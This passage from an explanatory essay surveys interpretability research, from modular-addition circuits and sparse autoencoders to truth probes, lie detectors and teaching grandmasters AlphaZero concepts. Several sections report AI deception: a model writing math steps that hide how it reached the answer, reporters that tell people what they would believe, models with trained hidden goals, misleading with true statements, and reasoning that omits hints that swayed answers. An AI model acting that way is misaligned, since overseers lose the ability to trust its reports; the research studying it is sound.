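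The network memorised its training examples early but answered new ones badly until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it improved abruptly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By tracking the five circles, Nanda and colleagues found that the addition algorithm had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400, although the network's scores on held-out examples had not shown this. The abrupt improvement came as the network lost what it had memorised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since analysed mathematically how training produces such circles from random starting values.

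### The same answers by another route

Other networks learn to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A standard transformer used the clock algorithm. But a version with its attention fixed, so that it couldn't easily multiply two inputs, placed the two numbers on circles and took the point halfway between them. On each circle, the midpoints for a given answer all lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The paper calls this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the circle into slices.

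The two algorithms give an answer c nearly the same score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor falls to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though their sums differ. The researchers used this to tell the algorithms apart. When they left the altered network with only one circle, it failed for particular differences between the numbers, as the pizza formula predicts, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, each of which can compensate where another fails, its accuracy was 91.4%.

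The clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted it as a rough account of a network that was doing something else. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies such networks. If that is right, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

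Several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can build XOR from simpler steps in different ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The network had only two layers of three activations between its inputs and output, so the team could test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations of the steps inside each one.

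They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms passed a strict causal test, in which changing a step of the algorithm had to have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. In total, the two algorithms fit the network in 159 ways. Larger networks generally had more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

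One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less so for someone who wants to know what it has learned. Some interventions may also work by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use. However, XOR is an especially hard case because it has only four basic inputs, which give few chances to rule out an explanation. The addition network has thousands of inputs, and the clock and pizza formulas make different predictions for many of them.

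### Finding features without naming them first

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to interpret one small network trained on one task. Large language models are harder to interpret, partly because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two activations can represent three features whose directions are 120° apart, if the features rarely occur together.

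Sparse autoencoders try to recover these features without a list of concepts to look for. An autoencoder turns the activations in a layer into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them 0. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training minimises:

(distance between the real and rebuilt activations)² + λ × sum of the strengths

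Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild them from two features, one pointing along each activation, with strengths of 3 and 4. It could also use a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

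To find out what a feature means, researchers usually give a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask for a short description, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Accurate predictions give the feature a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked these scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had checked saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. In many cases, particularly with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

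The features may still have reflected real structure in the text. A random network may pass much of that structure on, so the autoencoder could be describing the text accurately rather than anything the model learned. The features also differed in a way the scores didn't capture. In random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a few, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for more abstract concepts would. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

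Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a space of 100 activations, and generated data in which about 20 features were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variation.

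The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained versions scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. The constrained versions did as well or better on a causal test in which researchers swap feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language as French.

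"Close to random" somewhat overstates how random the directions were, since each could move up to 37° from its starting point and so could still learn a good deal. Versions with completely fixed random directions did worse on the causal test, scoring about 0.6 compared with about 0.73. But they matched ordinary autoencoders on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of autoencoders.

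In studies from 2025, autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. People who already know which concept they want can train an ordinary probe, which is much simpler. Autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, which is also when their results are hardest to check.

### Tracing steps in a language model

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. To show those steps, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a replacement for some of the model's internal calculations. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the original calculations instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. The researchers can then draw a graph for a given prompt, showing how strongly each word and feature affects later features and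 the final output.

The replacement is imperfect, and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use it. A full replacement model runs on the predicted values alone, so its errors build up from layer to layer. A local replacement model restores the original calculation for the prompt under study by adding back what the predictions missed. Its graph therefore contains error nodes, which represent unexplained effects.

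According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. This is probably the closest available measure of how much of a language model's behaviour the method explains, but it shows how often the two models agree, not how well the original is understood, and the clock formula also matched most of the pizza network's behaviour. Features can also link an early layer directly to a much later one, so a graph may show one step where the original model takes several. According to the same summary, the method holds the model's attention fixed, so a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others.

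In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in ten investigations of behaviours such as multi-step reasoning and planning ahead. The paper describes the graphs as a partial trace that suggests hypotheses, which the researchers tested by changing features and observing the effect. For any particular finding, these tests matter more than the 50% figure because they involve the original model. *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the study, reports that it used about 30 million features and that the researchers acknowledge capturing only a fraction of the model's computation.

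Outside researchers can now repeat this kind of work on models whose parameters are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have reimplemented the method, and that one software library, *circuit-tracer*, supports small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The library also lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, says that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. In two of the cases they did trace, Claude worked backwards. When writing a rhyming line, it chose the final word first and then built the line to reach it. In a math problem, it started from the number the calculation was supposed to reach and then produced steps leading there. Anyone who read only those steps would have been wrong about where the answer came from.

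## Can a language model be asked what it knows?

Asking a language model a question is much easier than reading its activations, but training shapes the reply. Developers reward replies that people rate highly, so a model may learn to give the answer people expect even when its activations contain a better one. Its explanations may also misrepresent how it reached an answer. In the math problem, for example, Claude started from the expected result, but its written steps hid this. Anyone who asks a model what it knows therefore needs a way to check the reply, which is easiest when they already know the answer.

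### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's devices. Its predictor takes the view from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and judge whether it looks good. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video people would approve.

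Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would still look fine. The predictor could get such a video right only by working out that something would happen to the camera, so it must contain that information somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

An obvious solution is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so they would train the reporter on those and hope it also answered truthfully in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if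 the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
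| A thief takes it and fakes the camera's picture | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters get those right. If the labellers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Extra cameras might catch some tampering, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even if the system could fool every camera.

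Christiano and colleagues' argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it probably would. They also assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a tidy network of probabilities. They acknowledge that real models don't, but think a method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to be safe in a messier one.

### A probe trained without answers

The problem with the reporter comes from training it on human answers, so Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe like those used to find chess concepts in AlphaZero, but without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

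The researchers start with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They run both through the language model and record its activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average for all "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises:

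[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second is large when neither is close to 0. Without the second term, a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a perfect score. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both, the total would be 0.25.

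Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any general leaning towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the method without labels missed some of the information in the models.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the activations still held the right answers when the output became less reliable.

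### Other things that are consistent

Properties other than truth also satisfy the formula. A probe could answer "yes" to every question with an even number of letters. For those questions it gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, so its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by answering according to any yes-or-no property of the questions.

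The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the team tested this with film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review and trained probes on a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them detected the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes mostly learned to predict her opinion. Such a probe is much like the human simulator in the vault, though the prompt made Alice very prominent by calling her an expert whom everyone copies.

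*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the method on plain factual statements and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Many had only learned which sentences contained a negation, although subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

They also give a reason to doubt that a better version would work. Suppose the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed is 0.7. The probability that it is false or not commonly believed must then be 0.3, so the two add up to 1, just as the probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false do. Testing for more of the laws of probability would rule out some properties other than truth, but not all of them.

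Labelling the training statements as true or false doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes on labelled statements about topics such as animals and cities. These probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

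Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model "believes". Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, researchers have to show that the model uses what the probe finds.

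### Checking a lie detector

Later work suggests that truth probes are more useful but less universal than they first appeared. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has a single direction for truth, but reports that probes generalise well to new kinds of question. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the direction appears in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning. They also found that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction considerably. A probe that works on capital cities may therefore fail on arithmetic, or on the same statements about capitals if the prompt changes.

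To test a probe as a lie detector, researchers need a model that they know is lying. A false statement isn't enough to show this, because the model may be mistaken. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney confirmed these beliefs by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer, and by checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When ordinary models followed a prompt to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

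*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more encouraging. Its probes, trained on an unusually large collection of deceptive text, ranked transcripts with a model's true hidden goal above those with other goals up to 99.7% of the time. This is the best result from one evaluation and doesn't refute Cooney's, but it suggests that better training data can help a lot. In both studies, researchers could check the detector's output against a secret they had trained into the model. Nobody can make that check for a belief that a model acquired by accident.

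Deception doesn't require a false statement. A shopkeeper who wants to send a customer away can truthfully say that the shop usually closes at five, even if it is open later that day. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably mislead with true statements. A probe for false statements isn't designed to detect this kind of deception.

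### Facts that a model stores but doesn't state

A model can fail to state a fact without any pressure to deceive. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and paired every right answer with every wrong one. A model's knowledge, by a given way of scoring answers, is then:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

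One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. For one of Google's Gemma models, the results were:

| How the researchers scored each answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability that the model says "True" when asked if the answer is right | 5 of 8 |
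| Probe on the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

The team repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method that used only the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The practical gain was small, because the probe can't select an answer that the model never writes. Models were right 21.2% of the time by default, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%.

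Some knowledge that seems hidden in a model's activations can be read from its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "YES" every time, though half the conclusions didn't follow. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe of the model's activations scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO", a much simpler measure, did so 89% of the time. The model always said "YES" because this gap was above zero even for invalid conclusions. Raising the cut-off above zero increased its accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its activations. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

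The probe's advantage almost disappeared with a larger model. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten visible features of the text can predict correctness at least as well as a probe. A probe may therefore detect what right answers tend to look like.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain the Volvo result, because moving the cut-off doesn't change which answer ranks higher. Visible features might explain some of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, although all their candidates answer the same question, which leaves fewer superficial differences for a probe to rely on. These models seem to store some facts they can't readily state, but the 40% figure may overstate how much only a probe can reach.

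Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, look for stored facts using only a model's outputs. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. A model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

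GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer immediately. When the models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. People can often reach such knowledge by asking differently or allowing more time, and they can check the answers against Wikipedia. Where no such record exists, they can't use this method to distinguish a recovered fact from a good guess.

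### How often models guess

Models would be easier to question if they admitted when they didn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The company's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

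hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer)

The rate varies widely between leading models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have rates of 4%.

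A model can have a high hallucination rate even though most of its answers are right, and a low rate even though it knows little. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, which gives it a high hallucination rate, but when it answers, it is right about 87% of the time (79 out of 91). Suppose another model gets only 40% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It would be wrong on 2.4% of all questions and right about 94% of the time when it answered, so someone who couldn't check its answers might prefer it, despite its many refusals.

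These rates come from questions with known answers. They are a good guide to similar questions, but nobody can calculate a rate for questions that people can't answer.

### Reasoning that omits the reason

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation a questioner wants. Researchers test whether this reasoning is complete by adding something to the prompt that they know will influence the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a suggestion that someone favours a particular option. If a hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

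The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited the models to agree with someone. In earlier tests that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints as little as 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as little as 25%.

A model's reasoning can also reveal influences that its final answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. A user who sees only the final answer would miss the influence in about two thirds of these cases.

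The test works because the researchers control the hint and can see what the model answers without it. The test can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, but an explanation that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the real influences to compare the explanation with.

### Whether a model can observe itself

Asking a model about its own workings assumes that it observes them, which Levinstein and Herrmann doubt. They argue that a model asked about its beliefs only needs to give a reasonable reply that fits its training, and it can do that without consulting its own activations. Similarly, someone who has read a lot about nerves could talk about their own brain without having observed it.

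If a model has special access to itself, it should be able to tell us something that an outsider couldn't work out. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a way to look for such information. Researchers train one probe to predict from a model's activations whether that model will answer a question correctly, and another to make the same prediction from a different model's activations. Both probes may succeed because some questions are hard for any model. The first model's activations contain what the paper calls privileged knowledge only if they give better predictions than the other model's. An example of such knowledge is whether the model managed to retrieve the fact.

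Finding privileged knowledge still wouldn't show that the model can report it. To test that, researchers can add a concept vector to the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. They know the right answer because they chose the vector. But a vector for cats may make the model write about cats, so a reply that mentions cats isn't by itself evidence of self-observation. The model would have to report the change before the vector had affected anything it could read in its own text, and rarely report a change when nobody had added a vector.

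Another approach is to train a separate language model, called a decoder, to describe the first model's activations in words. The decoder has the same weakness as the reporter in the vault. People can train it only on activations whose content they already know, such as those from a text they have read, so it might learn to describe what such texts usually contain instead of what the first model has inferred from them. To help distinguish the two, people could alter the activations in a known way and check whether the description changes to match.

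### New words for machine concepts

All of these methods are meant to find an answer in words people already have. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Such a mapping should exist for the diamond, because people know what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal. But a concept that only the machine has may have no matching human word.

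Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose that people and models share new words. Some would name human concepts that people want to teach a model, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word must be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. "Activation 4,017 is 0.3" is too detailed, for example, and "the model likes this position" is too vague.

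In one demonstration, researchers taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its replies and another that makes them more varied. Anyone can check the first word's effect by counting the words in a reply. But people already understood length and variety, so these examples show only that a model can learn a new word from people.

It is harder to check whether a person has learned a word for a machine concept, because they can't look up its meaning anywhere. A held-out test would help here too. The model could label new cases with the word, and the person could label the same cases without seeing the model's answers. If they agreed much more often than chance, and simpler words such as "long" or "positive" didn't explain the agreement, the person would have learned to use the word as the model does.

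## Can people learn what a machine has learned?

The idea of testing people on new cases while hiding the machine's answers predates language models. In 1988, the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning partly by what it does for people. A system meets his weak criterion if it predicts better after receiving more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state its hypothesis in a form people can read. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that studying the hypothesis enable people to perform the task better themselves.

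The little mail filter meets the weak criterion, and it meets the strong one once somebody extracts its rule that a message with a link is junk. It meets the ultra-strong one only if people who read the rule sort new mail better than people who only looked through the same labelled messages. Research on readable models often leaves out this test. Craven and Shavlik, for example, measured how well their extracted trees matched a network, but not whether anyone diagnosed heart disease better after reading one.

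People can learn a good deal from examples alone, so improvement after reading a rule doesn't show that the rule helped. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) therefore define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

If the effect is negative, the explanation did harm.

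### Teaching a disguised game

Ai and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Muggleton and others with the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. In that study, a computer learned a logic program (a set of if-then rules) from examples, and people who read the rules classified new examples more accurately. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether such rules could also make people worse at a task.

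Their system, MIPlain, learned how the first player can win at noughts and crosses. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain English, the rules are:

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
3. To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair and, once your opponent has blocked it, leaves you able to win in two.

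The rule for winning in two moves works because an opponent with no pairs can't win on the next turn and can block only one of your pairs.

In early trials with undergraduates, schoolchildren and online workers, explanations based on these rules had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as nine territories on three islands, with each territory marked with symbols for resources. A player wins by holding every territory on one island or three territories with the same resource. Each island or resource corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, so the same strategy wins, but few people would notice the resemblance.

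Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then practised on nine more, choosing between two moves and seeing which was right. One group also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, of why the right move won and the wrong one didn't. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15 positions.

The main comparison was between 29 online participants who had seen explanations and 29 who had practised alone, all with middling initial scores. In positions they could win in two moves, those who had seen explanations did better (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if explanations had no effect). Explanations made no difference in positions they could win in one move. In positions that took three moves, the scores of people who had seen explanations fell (p = 0.005).

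The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Comparing three kinds of position gives about a 14% chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck (1 − 0.95³). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.017. Only the harmful result passes this stricter test. A second experiment with students can't settle the matter, because only two of the nine people in its main comparison practised without explanations.

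### When a rule is worth learning

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is small enough for people to take in and using it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

They measure a rule's size by how many possible rules a learner might have to search through to find it. Longer rules consist of several clauses, which are single if-then statements. In this game, MIPlain builds each clause from four templates and two basic ideas, making a move and counting pairs. The formula for n clauses comes to:

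possible rules = 4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ

Two clauses allow 1,024 possibilities, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. The researchers estimated from participants' descriptions of their strategies that the online group could take in about two clauses and the students about four. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. People probably learned only part of it, and following part of a strategy can be worse than working things out for oneself.

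They estimate mental effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board as a whole and one for each square. Considering a move from that board takes 12, the same move with the resulting board filled in takes 21, and recognising success takes 1, for a total of 34. Counting pairs saves effort when a win is two moves away, because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply, but not when the win is one move away, because the player only has to look for a line to complete.

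This is a sensible account, but the experiment didn't test it independently. The researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from some of the same people whose results the limits are meant to explain. They could test it better by measuring the limit in one group and using it to predict which explanations would harm another group's results.

Teachers may be able to get round the limit by introducing a long rule in stages. Ai reports in *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching* that people did better when the teaching built on simpler concepts. Some novices who received explanations of increasingly complex concepts then developed efficient algorithms themselves.

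The Island Game experiment also gives some idea of how much people understood, because the researchers asked 30 of the online participants to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. For wins in two moves, people who had seen explanations described the strategy well in 2 of 37 answers, and people who had practised alone did so in 1 of 33. The students did better, with 9 of 23 good answers from those who had seen explanations and 1 of 9 from those who had practised alone. Nobody in either group gave a good description of how to win in three moves. Explanations can evidently help people choose better moves even if few of them can say why the moves are better.

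### Ideas from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that strong chess players didn't have, and then teach them to people. This was hard because a new idea has no name and no list of examples to guide the search. McGrath and colleagues had already found human concepts in the program, but they knew which concepts to look for.

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's search. Before choosing a move, the program examines many possible continuations, or lines. The researchers compared the activations along a line it preferred with those along a line it rejected, and looked for a concept vector v for which:

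v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … is higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one

Each z is an activation, as in a probe. Many vectors satisfy this condition, so the method favours sparse ones, in which most of the numbers are 0. Suppose two activations are 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 1 in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. The vector (1, 5) also works, giving 8 and 6, but the 5 contributes nothing to the difference, so the method favours (1, 0).

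A vector found in this way might be useless to anyone else, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which the concept was strongly present, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Another filter removed concepts that people probably already had. The researchers summarised the activations from human games with a limited set of directions, did the same for AlphaZero's own games, and checked which set could rebuild the concept vector more accurately. They discarded a concept if the set from AlphaZero's games was no more accurate, which removed 27.1% of the concepts still left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

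The first filter makes clever use of transfer, but a person may still be unable to learn a concept that one network can learn from another. The second filter compares games, which may not show everything grandmasters know. They may know an idea well but rarely have a chance to use it, or avoid it because it is risky for a human player.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters then took a three-phase test. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each phase had 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the other.

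| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

In total, the players got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each was equally likely to get better or worse. The first grandmaster's result is the most striking. If that player had learned nothing and all 24 puzzles were equally hard, the chance that all five correct answers would come in the last 12 is:

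(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 1.9%

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though more likely than 1.9% suggests, because this was the best of four results. The fourth grandmaster's gain of one puzzle could easily be chance.

Even if the improvement was real, it may not have come from the concepts. The study had no control group, so the players might have improved through practice with this kind of puzzle. They might also have noticed that AlphaZero often prefers surprising moves and begun to distrust their first choice. A control group of other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's calculations in unrelated positions. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been responsible.

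AlphaZero plays much better than any person and usually chooses good moves, so counting only its move as correct is partly reasonable. But a move can be good for AlphaZero because it will find the precise moves that have to follow. A grandmaster who copied the first move and then missed the next one might have done better with a more familiar plan. Playing out the positions against a strong opponent would show whether the new choices won more games.

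The teaching did not work for every concept. Each player's puzzles covered several concepts, and the fourth grandmaster had a net gain of only one puzzle, so that player must have failed to improve on at least one concept. The percentages alone can't show whether that concept was too difficult, poorly illustrated or not really a single idea.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), concludes that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". One convincing case would be enough to show this. The first grandmaster's results come close, but a convincing case would need a control group and more puzzles.

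### Teaching beginners with highlighted pictures

Experiments with beginners can include far more people, but the beginners usually learn what experts already know. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), online workers learned to sort images into categories, with about 40 people in each condition. After every answer, some saw only the correct label, while others also saw the important parts of the image highlighted. Those who saw highlights did better on the test images in every dataset.

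Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues tried something similar with breast X-rays in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems* (2024). They trained a network on doctors' labels and used GradCAM, one of the methods that had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, to highlight the regions that mattered to its answers. The 249 participants had no prior training. In each of ten rounds, they saw two labelled images, one with cancer and one without, and then classified four new images. About half also saw the highlights on the labelled images.

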